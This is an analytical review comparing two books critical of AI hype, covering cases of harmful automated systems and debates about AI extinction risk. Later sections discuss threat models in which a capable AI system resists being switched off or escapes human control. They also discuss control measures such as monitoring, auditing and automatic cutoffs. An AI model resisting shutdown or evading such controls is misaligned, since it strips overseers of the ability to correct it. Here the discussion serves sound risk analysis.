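*The AI Con* uses the linguistic argument against marketing. Bender and Hanna define hype as the "aggrandizement" of a person, product or technique that the listener must buy or invest in quickly or miss out on pleasure, money or market share. They add that AI hype sells something, as all technology hype does, but also connects the sale to a popular fantasy of sentient machines.

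Bender and Hanna argue that companies use "AI" when they profit from persuading buyers that a product resembles a human being. Calculators beat people at arithmetic, yet nobody sells them as AI. Putting a photo-sharpening tool and a chatbot under one name makes both seem cleverer than either would alone, and makes buyers readier to trust a program that decides who gets welfare benefits. Bender and Hanna list five kinds of automation to counter this effect. Once someone asks what a product automates, the chatbot's fluency is no longer a reason to trust the benefits software. Bender traces the practice back to the proposal for a 1956 summer project at Dartmouth College, which introduced the term. John McCarthy and his co-authors needed a name that would tie unrelated problems together for a funder and distinguish their project from cybernetics, a rival field.

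The advice is useful to anyone buying software, though Bender and Hanna do not always follow it. LLRX's *Book Review* faults them for not separating older predictive systems from generative ones, so readers may hold the failures of one against the other. The claim that these are all separate, purpose-built systems is also out of date. It is still true of a program that predicts protein shapes, but a single LLM can now translate, transcribe handwriting, sort photographs and write software, which covers several of the five kinds. A vague label also does not limit what a product can do. The blog reviewer points out that people know things even though philosophers have no agreed definition of knowledge.

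### From "no understanding" to "no threat"

Chapter 1 of *The AI Con* opens with p(doom), which Bender and Hanna describe as a trope about "machines with minds of their own". They compare it with HAL 9000, *The Matrix*, *Frankenstein* and the golem, and say that claims that we live a step away from science fiction "have little basis in reality". They then introduce ELIZA and adopt Weizenbaum's aim of teaching the public that such programs do not think. In Chapter 2, "It's Alive! The Hype of Thinking Machines", they argue that a machine can seem to match a human mind only after someone has reduced the human mind to computation. In a favorable review, *The ouroboros of hype*, Walters (2025) notes how much of the case against "AI" depends on separating language from thinking.

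Bender and Hanna argue that a model with only the form of language understands nothing, and so has no mind of its own. They conclude that the catastrophe in stories about AI is fiction, because it requires a machine that does have a mind of its own.

This argument fails as a proof. Its premise about form concerns LLMs, whereas warnings of extinction are mostly about systems that nobody has built yet. A system that doesn't understand language might also still plan well, as chess programs do without any language.

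The argument works better as an attack on one reason for believing in machine minds. Many people first took the idea seriously when a chatbot talked to them like a person. If readers only imagine a person behind the text, that experience is very weak evidence. But Bostrom and Russell published their books before ChatGPT existed, so a chatbot's fluency cannot have been their reason. The argument also does not apply to worries based on what systems do, such as finding flaws in software.

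### What a model can learn

The step from "the training data contain no intents" to "the model cannot learn about them" assumes that text holds too little information about the world outside it. But people write about a shared world, and its regularities show up in their writing. In 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found that they could use a simple linear formula to recover the latitude and longitude of cities and landmarks from the internal activity of Llama 2, a language model trained on text. Bender could answer that these coordinates are still only numbers, with nothing tying them to a real city such as Marseille. That is fair, but a model that encodes roughly where French cities are has learned more than which words go together.

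In 2021, William Merrill and three colleagues studied mathematically the limits on learning meaning from text alone. They considered "assertions", text that gives indirect clues to meaning, such as a line of code stating that two expressions are equal. If every expression has the same value wherever it appears, a learner can use assertions to build representations that preserve which expressions mean the same. If values depend on context, as they do with variables in a program, the task can become impossible for any computer. Natural language depends heavily on context, so the result offers Bender some support, but it counts against a blanket claim that form never suffices. Bender and Koller were also more guarded in 2020 than *The AI Con* is, allowing that the language models of the time had probably learned an incomplete reflection of meaning.

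Developers also no longer train models on text alone. They pair text with images, adjust models according to human ratings, and let models write programs, run them and learn from whether they work. Bender and Koller had imagined a model that reads all the Java code on the internet without ever seeing a program's inputs or outputs, and said that it could not run a program. They considered the objection that published code often includes tests, which pair inputs with expected results, and replied that a learner equipped to interpret such tests would have partial grounding, meaning a partial connection to something beyond form. By that standard, a model that learns by running its own code also has partial grounding.

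The blog reviewer complains that *The AI Con* discusses only the text-prediction stage. Bender and Hanna were writing in late 2024, when training beyond that stage was less prominent, but Bender still wrote in a January 2026 article that LLMs are "only manipulating linguistic form". In that article she treats human feedback as hidden, badly paid labor, which is a separate matter from what the model learns from it. If she counted pixels and test results as form too, the light reaching a human eye would also be form, and the distinction between form and meaning would no longer separate people from machines.

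Bender argues that a benchmark result does not establish reasoning unless someone can explain how the system produced it, and that testers may be reading "reasoning" into word statistics. Interpretability research, which examines what happens inside a model, therefore bears more directly on her position than test scores do. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how one of their models completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found that internal features representing Texas were active between the prompt and the answer, "Austin". When they replaced those features with the ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". When writing rhyming verse, the model often chose the rhyme word before composing the line that led up to it.

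This is hard to reconcile with haphazard stitching. The evidence is limited, since the researchers worked with a simplified copy of the model, got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and were studying their own company's product. It also doesn't establish communicative intent, which is what Bender and Koller mean by meaning, because a model could represent Texas and use it to reach a conclusion without intending to communicate anything.

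### Danger without understanding

Even if Bender is right that no LLM understands language, the extinction argument can survive, because steps 3 to 5 of the six-step case concern what a system does. The blog reviewer writes that AIs steering the world in some direction "don't need to have a conscious mind to kill you". A chess program may not understand chess at all, and it prefers winning positions only in the sense that it picks moves that lead to them, but it still beats people who understand the game far better.

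Bender and Hanna do not answer this in their main description of the scenario. In a passage the reviewer quotes from Chapter 6, they describe machines becoming "sentient" enough to have preferences and interests of their own, which assumes that the threat requires a mind. They also make objections that do not depend on sentience. They see no solid evidence that current research leads to general intelligence, and they want extraordinary evidence for an extraordinary claim. They reject alignment research because they say it assumes the development of AI is inevitable. The lack of evidence would be a serious objection if it held, which depends on what systems can now do. The objection about inevitability is weaker. The reviewer replies that someone can prepare for bioweapons without believing they are inevitable. Yudkowsky and Soares also want governments to halt the development of superintelligence,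 which would be pointless if nobody could prevent it.

Bender's better answer is about responsibility. In September 2025 the Albanian government announced that a chatbot called Diella would become a cabinet minister and decide public tenders, to prevent corruption. Bender thinks such decisions almost certainly require judgment, so officials who let the chatbot make them are shirking their duty. The system is dangerous here because it doesn't understand and people act as if it did. She quotes Weizenbaum's warning against giving computers "tasks that demand wisdom", and she objects to phrases that credit a machine with what people did with it. So she, too, accepts that a system can do harm without understanding. Her remedy is to hold the people who deploy the system accountable, which works as long as they can switch it off. According to step 4 of the six-step case, a capable system may have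 reason to prevent that, and her argument about form and meaning doesn't show that it couldn't.

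## Case reports: AI systems that failed or did harm in use

Bender's point about responsibility depends on cases in which people trusted software they should not have trusted. Such cases fill much of Bender and Hanna's *The AI Con*, which draws them from anything sold as AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI Snake Oil*, which concentrates on predictive AI.

### Why Narayanan and Kapoor expect predictive AI to keep failing

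In an excerpt that Spike reprints, Narayanan and Kapoor write that predictive AI "will likely never work, because of the inherent difficulties in predicting human behavior". They accept that data can show broad patterns, for example that people with jobs are more likely to repay loans, but they object to using such patterns to decide what happens to one person.

Part of the trouble with risk scores is that the data omit important facts. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine three defendants of the same age, with the same number of past offenses and the same number of relatives with criminal records. One is remorseful, one was arrested by mistake, and one is eager to finish the crime. All three get the same risk score.

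People also change their behavior when they know what raises their score. One proposed system would have given donated kidneys to the patients likely to live longest after a transplant. Patients whose kidneys failed young would have had the best chance of getting one, which would have weakened the incentive to look after one's kidneys. Patients and doctors noticed this during the design, and the planners dropped the idea.

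An accurate prediction can also lead to a bad decision. The newsletter Creative Good recounts a hospital case from the book, in which a model found that pneumonia patients with asthma recovered faster than others. They recovered faster because doctors knew that asthma made pneumonia dangerous and gave them more intensive care. A hospital that used the prediction to send these patients home would have taken that care away.

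The academic work behind this part of the book is more cautious. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues argue in *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023) that such a tool is illegitimate by default unless its developer can justify how it avoids these flaws. Better design can deal with some of the flaws, as the kidney case shows, but it can't supply information that nobody has.

### The Fragile Families Challenge

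The best evidence that lives are hard to predict comes from a contest. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, a group that included Narayanan, used a study that had followed thousands of children born in large US cities around 2000. Interviewers had questioned parents, teachers and the children themselves, and had tested and measured the children at home. The organizers gave contestants 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, covering birth to age nine. They also released six outcomes at age fifteen for half the families: the child's school grades and grit, and whether the household had suffered eviction, material hardship, a parent's layoff or a parent's entry into job training. (The last two concerned the child's main caregiver, usually a parent.)

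The contestants had to predict the same outcomes for the other half, which the organizers kept back. In 2017, 160 teams submitted valid entries, many of them using machine learning. The organizers scored each entry with a version of R²:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors of the predictions) / (sum of squared errors from guessing the average for everyone)

An R² of 0 means the predictions were no better than using the average for every family, and 1 means they were perfect. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. An R² of 0.2 means the typical error was only about 11 percent smaller than when using the average. The best entries were only slightly better than a simple formula with four variables: the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education at the child's birth, and the same outcome, or something close to it,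 at age nine.

The teams' predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes, and nearly all the teams mispredicted the same families, such as those with a child whose grades were unusually high or low. This suggests that the data or chance limited accuracy, and that a better algorithm would not have helped much.

Salganik and colleagues tested six outcomes in one study, and they warn that predictability probably varies with the outcome, the data and the length of time. The organizers removed genetic and geographic data to protect privacy, and government records might work better or worse than interviews.

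A low R² also doesn't make a model useless. Suppose that 50 families in a thousand will face eviction, and that a model flags 100 families, of whom 15 are among the 50. Its R² is only about 0.02. A city that offers those 100 families help with rent will reach 15 who need it, compared with about 5 if it chose 100 at random. But a landlord who refuses to rent to the same 100 will be wrong about 85 of them. "Likely never work" is therefore fair for software used to decide an individual's fate, but too sweeping for software used to decide where to offer help.

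### Risk scores, sepsis alerts and hiring tools

Many courts use software to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime if released. Narayanan and Kapoor write that such tools are only slightly more accurate than random guessing. In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid checked the forecasts of the best-known tool, COMPAS, for defendants in a Florida county and found that about 65 percent were right. Whether that is only slightly better than chance is debatable. But people with no legal training, recruited online, did about as well. So did a formula that used only age and the number of previous convictions, while COMPAS draws on 137 pieces of information. The result resembles that of the Fragile Families Challenge.

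The psychologist Michael Inzlicht, in *Predictive AI is Terrible (just not as terrible as humans)*, objects that predictive AI should be compared with human judgment, which he considers inconsistent, biased and usually worse. He is right about the comparison, but its result varies from case to case. Dressel and Farid's volunteers did as well as the software. In Toronto, officials used a tool to predict when beaches were safe for swimming. According to *The bait and switch behind AI risk prediction tools*, a post on Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter AI as Normal Technology, beaches stayed open on most of the days when the water was unsafe, and the tool did worse than the old method of testing for bacteria.

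Narayanan and Kapoor also discuss a program meant to warn hospital staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, a medical records software company, released it in 2017, and hundreds of US hospitals installed it. In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan found that 88 percent of its alerts were false alarms. That rate might be tolerable for a rare and deadly condition, but the program also missed about two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis.

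The program had done much better in Epic's own tests because of an error called data leakage, in which a model gets information during testing that it would not have in real use. One of the program's inputs was whether the patient had received antibiotics. A doctor who prescribes them usually suspects sepsis already, so the program got credit for detecting cases the doctor had already suspected. Epic stopped selling the one-size-fits-all version a year after the study.

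Less evidence is available on hiring tools. Narayanan and Kapoor know of no company that has published a peer-reviewed validation of its hiring software. Two leading vendors, HireVue and Pymetrics, commissioned outside audits but let the auditors check only for racial and gender bias. Such an audit can't show whether the software picks good employees, since a program that picked candidates at random would also treat every group alike.

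The lawsuits may also leave open whether the software works. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed Derek Mobley, who says Workday's screening software discriminated against him, to invite other applicants over forty to join his age-discrimination claim. A court can decide that claim without ruling on whether the software works. A suit against the insurer UnitedHealth bears more directly on accuracy. It concerns nH Predict, the program that produced the seventeen-day forecast for the 85-year-old Medicare patient. In February 2025 a judge let the patients' families proceed with a claim for breach of contract.

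### The arrests of Robert Williams and Porcha Woodruff

Both books discuss the same two arrests in Detroit but blame different things. Bender and Hanna use them in their first chapter as examples of the doom that already threatens some people. In January 2020 police arrested Robert Williams in front of his two young daughters. Facial recognition software had searched 49 million photographs and matched his driver's license photo to a frame from a surveillance video of a theft. The detectives did not admit the mistake until he held the printed frame next to his face. In February 2023 police arrested Porcha Woodruff on suspicion of stealing a car and held her for eleven hours. She was eight months pregnant, but the woman in the footage was not visibly pregnant. Woodruff began having contractions in custody. She and Williams are both Black, as are most people known to have suffered such errors.

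Narayanan and Kapoor blame the police more than the software. A security contractor who was not present at the theft helped identify Williams, and the police matched Woodruff to a 2015 photograph although they could have used one from 2021. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that face recognition differs from predictive AI because the information needed to identify a face is in the picture, and they cite tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in which the error rate fell fiftyfold in six years, to 0.08 percent in 2020. They worry more that face recognition works well and helps governments find peaceful protesters.

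Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between the two technologies is sound, but the 0.08 percent error rate is a poor guide to police work. It measures how often the best software, given good photographs, failed to find a person who was in the database. A detective often has a blurred video frame, and the thief may not be in the database. A larger database is more likely to contain an innocent person who looks like the thief, and the software may return that person as the top match. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that grainy footage leads to more false matches. But they also infer a "minuscule" error rate from the six false arrests they know of among hundreds of thousands of searches, which assumes that every false arrest has become public.

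Eight wrongful arrests after false face matches were known by January 2025, but there have probably been more. Fortune (2025) called the true total impossible to know. Police rarely disclose that a case began with a face match, and most US states don't require them to, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Rise in false digital arrests undermines trust in the rule of law*. In all eight known cases, police had skipped basic steps such as checking alibis, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's account of the cause.

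Detroit settled with Williams in 2024 and agreed that its police would no longer arrest anyone based solely on a face match. Other police forces still make the same mistake. Techdirt's *How AI Can Lead To False Arrests & Wrongful Convictions* reported in May 2026 that Angela Lipps had spent more than five months in jail because of such a mistake. Lipps is a white grandmother from Tennessee, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* treats her case as a sign that the errors will affect more groups as police use the technology more.

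### An exam algorithm and a legal brief

Bender and Hanna's cases from public services include the grading of British school-leavers in 2020. The pandemic had canceled their A-level exams, which decide university places, so officials used an algorithm that took account of earlier students' grades at the same school. A gifted student at a school with poor results could lose a place because of those grades. Students protested outside the prime minister's residence, and the government replaced the algorithm's grades with teachers' assessments. The algorithm may have been roughly right about each school's results as a whole but still wrong about individual students.

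Their workplace example is Steven Schwartz, a New York lawyer who in 2023 submitted a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the judge asked for the decisions, he handed in excerpts that were also fabricated. The court fined him and a colleague. Lawyers have kept doing this despite the publicity. By late 2025, a database run by the researcher Damien Charlotin had recorded several hundred such filings worldwide.

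Bender and Hanna see a common pattern in their cases, in which "someone oversold an automated system" and people relied on it and got hurt. This fits Schwartz well but the exam algorithm less well, because the exam regulator designed that itself. Bender and Hanna add that when a story of AI hype doesn't fit the pattern, the harm is mostly diffuse or undocumented. That may often be true, but it makes their claim hard to test, because a case with no known victim can't count against it.

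### What the cases establish

A well-documented case can show how a harm comes about, even without a large sample. The Epic study explains why a program that looked good in testing failed on the ward, so a hospital knows to check the inputs of the next program it buys for signs of a diagnosis. The Williams arrest shows that a single match can start a chain of errors that no officer stops.

Calculating a failure rate requires a count of all uses as well as failures. Charlotin's hundreds of filings could be a large or a tiny share of the briefs that lawyers write with chatbots. Authors who set out to expose bad products will also naturally select bad products. The Michigan study and the Fragile Families Challenge are much stronger evidence because the researchers counted successes as well as failures.

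### Predicting public events

Forecasting an election or a war differs from forecasting one person's life. Journalists, pollsters and statisticians publish a great deal about a coming election, and an LLM can read more of it than any person can, but almost nobody writes about whether a particular family will fall behind on the rent.

AI as Normal Technology's *Start reading the AI Snake Oil book online* (2024) summarizes the book's chapter on prediction, which is also pessimistic about predicting pandemics and the success of books and films. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor often cite Google Flu Trends, which began estimating flu outbreaks from people's searches in 2008. Within a few years its accuracy collapsed, partly because news coverage made healthy people search for flu and partly because Google kept changing its search page.

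LLMs have since improved at forecasting public events. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which puts the same questions about future events to models and to people. In October 2025 it reported that the best models still trailed superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, but were steadily gaining on them and would match them around the end of 2026 if the trend continued. This counts against the broader pessimism about forecasting. It doesn't affect the claim about individual lives, because reading more news would not have helped the 160 teams predict which child's grades were about to fall.

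### From bad products to extinction risk

The cases suggest that institutions buy tools nobody has shown to work and keep them after they fail. This fits Narayanan's view that broken institutions create the demand for broken AI. Narayanan and Kapoor call many hiring tools elaborate random number generators, but even these can satisfy a personnel department that only wants a shorter list of applicants. AI as Normal Technology adds that vendors sell their tools by promising full automation, then point to fine print requiring a person to make the final decision when something goes wrong. Buyers should therefore demand independent tests in the setting where they will use the tool.

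These reports don't rebut the six-step case. A sepsis program missed most cases of sepsis, but that is no evidence about what a much more capable system of a different design could do. Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim otherwise, and they make a separate, historical argument about extinction in another chapter. Bender and Hanna contrast the arrests with talk of p(doom), which they say distracts from such harms, but a false arrest in Detroit is compatible with any probability of a later catastrophe. Some of the harms in both books also come from systems that work, such as face recognition at protests and apps that make fake nude pictures of schoolgirls, and better technology makes those harms worse.

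From 2013, the Dutch tax authorities used an algorithm to look for childcare benefit fraud and accused parents on the basis of its statistical correlations. They wrongly accused about 30,000 parents, many of whom had to repay sums they could not afford. According to AI as Normal Technology, officials had reviewed each case before the algorithm was introduced, but afterwards nobody was in a position to override it, and it stayed in use for more than six years. The case helps Carlsmith's version of the extinction argument, which requires people to deploy systems they have good reason to distrust. The Dutch authorities did so with a far cruder system, which could not resist when the government finally shut it down.

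## Historical comparison: the case against existential risk in AI Snake Oil

Narayanan and Kapoor argue against extinction risk in Chapter 5 of *AI Snake Oil*, mostly by comparing AI with earlier stages of computing. They concede at the start that AGI is a "serious long-term possibility" and say they are excited about the potential of generative AI, despite the book's title. The law professor Paul Ohm (2026), in *The New "Normal"*, calls the book two books in one, with a title that describes only one of them, and suspects the publisher's marketing department was responsible.

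Narayanan and Kapoor largely accept step 1 of the six-step case. They dispute how fast AI will progress, whether a machine could overpower people, and which safeguards make sense. The Understanding AI article *Six principles for thinking about AI risk*, by a graduate of the Princeton program where Narayanan teaches, divides the chapter into six arguments and agrees with most of them.

### The ladder of generality

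The earliest computing devices did one job, such as tabulating a census. The general-purpose computers of the mid-twentieth century could do a new job as soon as someone wrote a program for it. With machine learning, nobody has to write the program, but someone still has to collect examples and choose a learning algorithm. With an LLM, a user can skip that too and describe the task in plain English.

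Narayanan and Kapoor picture these stages as rungs of a ladder, each of which reduces the work of getting a computer to do something new. They see no line between "general" AI and the rest, and so no reason to expect a sudden change. They admit that nobody knows which innovation will lead to the next rung or how many rungs remain. Yet they also write that "we're not very high up on the ladder yet", which is hard to know if the number of remaining rungs is unknown. Later rungs may also take less time to reach. One reader of Understanding AI objected that nobody can rule out that highly capable AI is a single breakthrough away.

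Narayanan and Kapoor took up this worry in April 2025 in *AI as Normal Technology*, a long essay whose title they later gave to their newsletter. They compare AI research to climbing a mountain with false summits. The organizers of the 1956 Dartmouth project hoped that ten men could make significant progress in two months. Later researchers aimed at the Turing test, which requires a machine to pass for a person in a text conversation. LLMs can arguably pass it, but they still can't do everything researchers had expected of such a machine. This history is a good reason to distrust claims that the summit is one step away, but it doesn't show that the summit is far off.

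In a follow-up post, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AGI isn't a useful milestone. In 2018 OpenAI defined it as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Whether AI outperforms a medical researcher depends partly on whether society lets it run large experiments on people, which they think society should not and will not do. On that definition, AGI describes the state of the world more than a machine. The point is sound for economic forecasts but matters less for extinction, because the six-step case concerns a system that acts without permission.

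### Self-improvement as decades of automated programming

Step 2 of the six-step case is that progress may be fast because AI speeds up AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that programmers have been automating their own work for decades. Early programmers wrote binary code by hand. Compilers then translated languages such as Fortran and COBOL into binary, and cloud services later cut the work of setting up a server from hours to a few clicks. Narayanan and Kapoor see generative AI, which turns English into code, as one more step in this series. Understanding AI adds that Meta used its older Llama models to generate training data for Llama 3.1.

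In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) objects that cars changed the world but "did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses". A compiler makes a programmer faster, but the programmer still decides what to build.

If people still do a tenth of the work of developing a model, at their usual speed, and machines do the rest instantly, development goes ten times as fast. If people do a hundredth of the work, it goes a hundred times as fast, and if they do none, human speed no longer limits it. Automating the last tenth can therefore matter more than automating the first nine tenths. *Understanding AI* suggests that AI development may be so automated by the time AGI arrives that AGI can't speed it up much. That is right only if something other than human labor is limiting research by then.

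Narayanan and Kapoor think several things will slow AI progress, including the need to collect data from people, the cost of computing power, and researchers' habit of crowding around popular ideas. But they also write "We could be wrong about this", and they want early warning systems for recursive self-improvement.

### Knowledge that has to come from the world

"Most human knowledge is tacit and cannot be codified," Narayanan and Kapoor write. They infer that beyond some point AI will have to learn by dealing with people, and that this will be slow because much of the most valuable knowledge comes from experiments such as drug trials and changes in tax policy. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan writes more bluntly that learning from the internet is over and that AI now has to learn by doing.

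Their example is self-driving cars. By the late 2010s many companies had prototypes with basic abilities, but a car also has to handle many rare situations that engineers can discover only on real streets. Waymo took more than a decade to start a driverless taxi service in Phoenix. In the 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor compare this with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess by playing against itself. Both systems improved in a loop in which better performance produced better data, which improved performance further. AlphaZero needed only a few hours because losing a game harms no one, but the cars needed two decades because a crash can kill someone, so companies could expand each round of testing only a little.

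The comparison suggests that learning is slow where mistakes have serious consequences and nobody can simulate the task well. By the same reasoning, it should be fast where mistakes have only minor ones. A program that writes software or looks for security flaws often gets feedback within seconds, and it can fail a million times without hurting anyone. In this respect those skills are closer to chess than to driving, and they would be among the most useful to a system trying to escape human control.

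Narayanan and Kapoor answer that much knowledge is unwritten and stays inside organizations, and that these organizations may refuse to share sensitive data with AI companies. The learning loop may therefore have to run separately in each industry, and sometimes in each firm. This is a strong reason to doubt that AI will soon replace most office workers, but an AI system may be able to do serious damage without knowing how individual firms work.

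### People with AI as the "superintelligent" beings

People who fear superintelligence often argue that humans dominate chimpanzees because humans are more intelligent, so a more intelligent machine could dominate humans. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that human power comes mainly from technology. Prehistoric people were biologically much like us but only slightly better than animals at shaping their surroundings. Compared with them, modern people are "superintelligent", and AI will make people more powerful still. Narayanan and Kapoor see no reason to think that AI acting alone, or against its makers, will be more capable than people using AI.

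The history is right, but chimpanzees have had just as long to invent technology and have not. People have these tools because of their brains, and a machine that could invent its own tools would share that advantage. The comparison also assumes that the AI on the human side helps. If it has the same faults as the system that has gone wrong, perhaps because both are copies of one model, people lose their advantage. Step 3 of the six-step case is about whether developers can prevent such faults.

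In the 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor restate the argument in terms of power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. Growing capability may give AI systems power, which may lead to a loss of human control. They accept that capability will probably keep growing indefinitely. They say people worried about superintelligence assume that capable systems will gain power, and so try to give those systems the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep capable systems from gaining power.

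Narayanan and Kapoor admit that a human working with a chess engine can hardly do better than defer to it. But they consider chess unusual because it rewards fast calculation. In many other tasks, they argue, chance limits how well anyone can do, and trained people are already near that limit. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

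Narayanan and Kapoor deserve credit for making predictions that events could prove wrong. Language models' gains on ForecastBench already challenge the one about forecasting, although a model that only matched the best human forecasters would not refute it. On persuasion, Narayanan and Kapoor discount experiments in which a chatbot talks volunteers into giving a £20 bonus to charity, because people often give to charity anyway. That makes their prediction harder to test, but it keeps the focus on dangerous cases, such as talking an employee into handing over a password.

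### Attackers, defenders and targets

Hackers have long had programs that find flaws in software much faster than a person can. One kind, called a fuzzer, feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs until one makes it crash. Narayanan and Kapoor note that the world has survived these tools because defenders use them too. A multibillion-dollar security industry does most of the development, and software makers test important programs before release. They conclude that such tools have, on balance, made software safer.

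This is their best historical evidence, because it concerns the activity that people now fear AI will transform. But defenders also have to fix the flaws they find. A hospital has to install the repair on every machine, often without interrupting care, while an attacker needs only one machine that the hospital missed. The reader who objected to the ladder also compared the argument to the claim that a good guy with a gun stops a bad guy with a gun. Narayanan and Kapoor have since become more cautious. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in May 2026, they recall that early internet attacks briefly but completely upset the balance, and that fifteen-year-olds could bring down leading websites. They expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be "at real risk" from AI-assisted attacks.

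In the chapter's last argument, Narayanan and Kapoor consider alignment research on a future superintelligence "inherently limited", since nobody can test a method on a system that does not exist. They would protect the likely targets of an attack instead. Scientists can already make dangerous viruses, for example, so stricter laboratory security and controls on the necessary materials would help whether or not an attacker used AI. Understanding AI adds that computers that control power plants should not be connected to the internet.

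These measures are sensible on almost any view of AI, but they protect only the targets someone has thought of, and a system able to outplan people could look for others. Testing methods on today's models can still be useful even though later models will differ, just as engineers learn from small bridges before they build long ones.

### Why they reject extinction probabilities

Two months before the book came out, Narayanan and Kapoor published *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that a forecaster has only three ways to convince a skeptic, and that none works for human extinction.

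Forecasters can estimate some risks by counting similar events. An insurer estimates the risk of a car accident from the records of similar drivers, but there are no records of events similar to human extinction caused by AI. Some people use the Industrial Revolution and the extinction of animal species as substitutes, but these provide no evidence about whether anyone will build a superintelligent machine or lose control of it.

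The forecaster can also calculate a probability from a theory. Astronomers do this for asteroids. Because impacts become rarer with size in a regular way, they can use thousands of small impacts to estimate the chance of a huge one. No comparable theory covers technological progress and government.

The remaining basis for an estimate is personal judgment. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade one another about the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, but few people changed their minds. The median estimate was 3 percent among the experts and 0.38 percent among the superforecasters. A quarter of the experts said 12 percent or more, and a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures close to zero.

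A good track record doesn't settle who is right, because ordinary forecasts hardly test a person's judgment of rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything they forecast, except that one of them never gives a probability below 1 percent. The other is better, but it would take about a trillion forecasts to show this reliably with the Brier score, a common scoring method. The number is so large partly because the two forecast different events in the example. If they forecast the same events, about a hundred thousand would be enough, which is still more than anyone makes.

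The criticism applies to Carlsmith's estimate of 5 percent, which rests on personal judgments, but it doesn't justify a lower number. One reader of *AI as Normal Technology* pointed out that the same uncertainty keeps Narayanan and Kapoor from being confident that restricting AI would increase the risk. A product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus replied in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that stating a probability lets people hold forecasters accountable. This argument is more convincing for forecasts of next year's AI progress than for forecasts of extinction, since nobody would be left after an extinction to check whether the forecast was right.

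Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that do good even if existential risk is negligible. They also argue that a state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Someone could accept this principle of legitimate government and still be very worried about existential risk.

### AI as Normal Technology

In the 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor extend the chapter into a general account of how AI will affect society. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so a normal technology can transform the world. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they stress that such a technology need not be mundane or predictable.

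The essay separates invention, which produces new methods such as LLMs, from innovation, which turns them into products. Individuals and firms then adopt the products, and diffusion is the wider process in which adoption grows and organizations, laws and habits adjust. Different factors limit the speed of each stage. When Narayanan, Kapoor and their colleagues collected about fifty uses of predictive AI, such as risk scores for defendants, they found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. Organizations are slow to adopt complex models for important decisions, partly because these models fail in ways that testing doesn't reveal.

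Adoption can also look faster than it is. By August 2024, 40 percent of US adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. The essay's main historical example is the electric motor. Factory owners gained little from electricity for nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. The gains came once they rebuilt their factories around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and managed workers.

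Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between an AI product being available and people using it. They argue that people need time to change how they work, even though AI reaches them over the existing internet and nobody has to lay cables or rebuild factories.

They also recommend ways to control AI that don't depend on perfect alignment. These methods fall between leaving an aligned system's decisions alone and having a person approve every action, which is so slow that the person soon approves actions without checking them. Operators can audit a system before use, monitor it for unusual behavior, and give it access only to the files and tools a task requires. Operators can also build automatic cutoffs, like the ones that halt stock trading during a sudden crash, and use simpler, more reliable programs to check more capable ones.

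Several of these methods come from computer security, where defenses are designed for opponents who look for ways around them, so they have some value even against a system that resists control. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a rebuttal by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, still disputes that control is enough without alignment.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect market forces to be the main reason people stay in control, because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be worth buying. Their own cases, such as the Dutch fraud program and the unproven hiring tools, are evidence against this. The essay doesn't cover military AI, although armed forces have strong reasons to deploy systems quickly and in secret.

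### Resilience against nonproliferation

Thompson calls the 2025 essay one of the best and wisest pieces of writing he has seen on AI. He accepts its account of the economy but disagrees on safety. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, he argues that AI is abnormal because it has risks that emerge without warning and that even its developers don't know about, and that this justifies "extraordinary regulations" to keep companies from selling dangerous products.

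In their reply two weeks later, Narayanan and Kapoor call a government measure extraordinary to the extent that it restricts people before any harm has occurred, burdens companies for what others may do with their products, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They contrast nonproliferation, the strategy of keeping dangerous capabilities in few hands, with resilience, which means preparing society to withstand and recover from attacks. Examples of resilience include paying people to report software flaws, testing the defenses of hospitals and power grids, and screening orders for synthetic DNA.

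*AI Snake Oil* argues that nonproliferation worked to some extent for nuclear weapons because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. It says AI has no such bottleneck because the main techniques are public and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best. To keep AI from spreading, governments would have to control more and more of what companies and researchers publish. The book cites the US government's attempt to restrict encryption software, which included a criminal investigation of a programmer. Courts and later governments undid those restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping.

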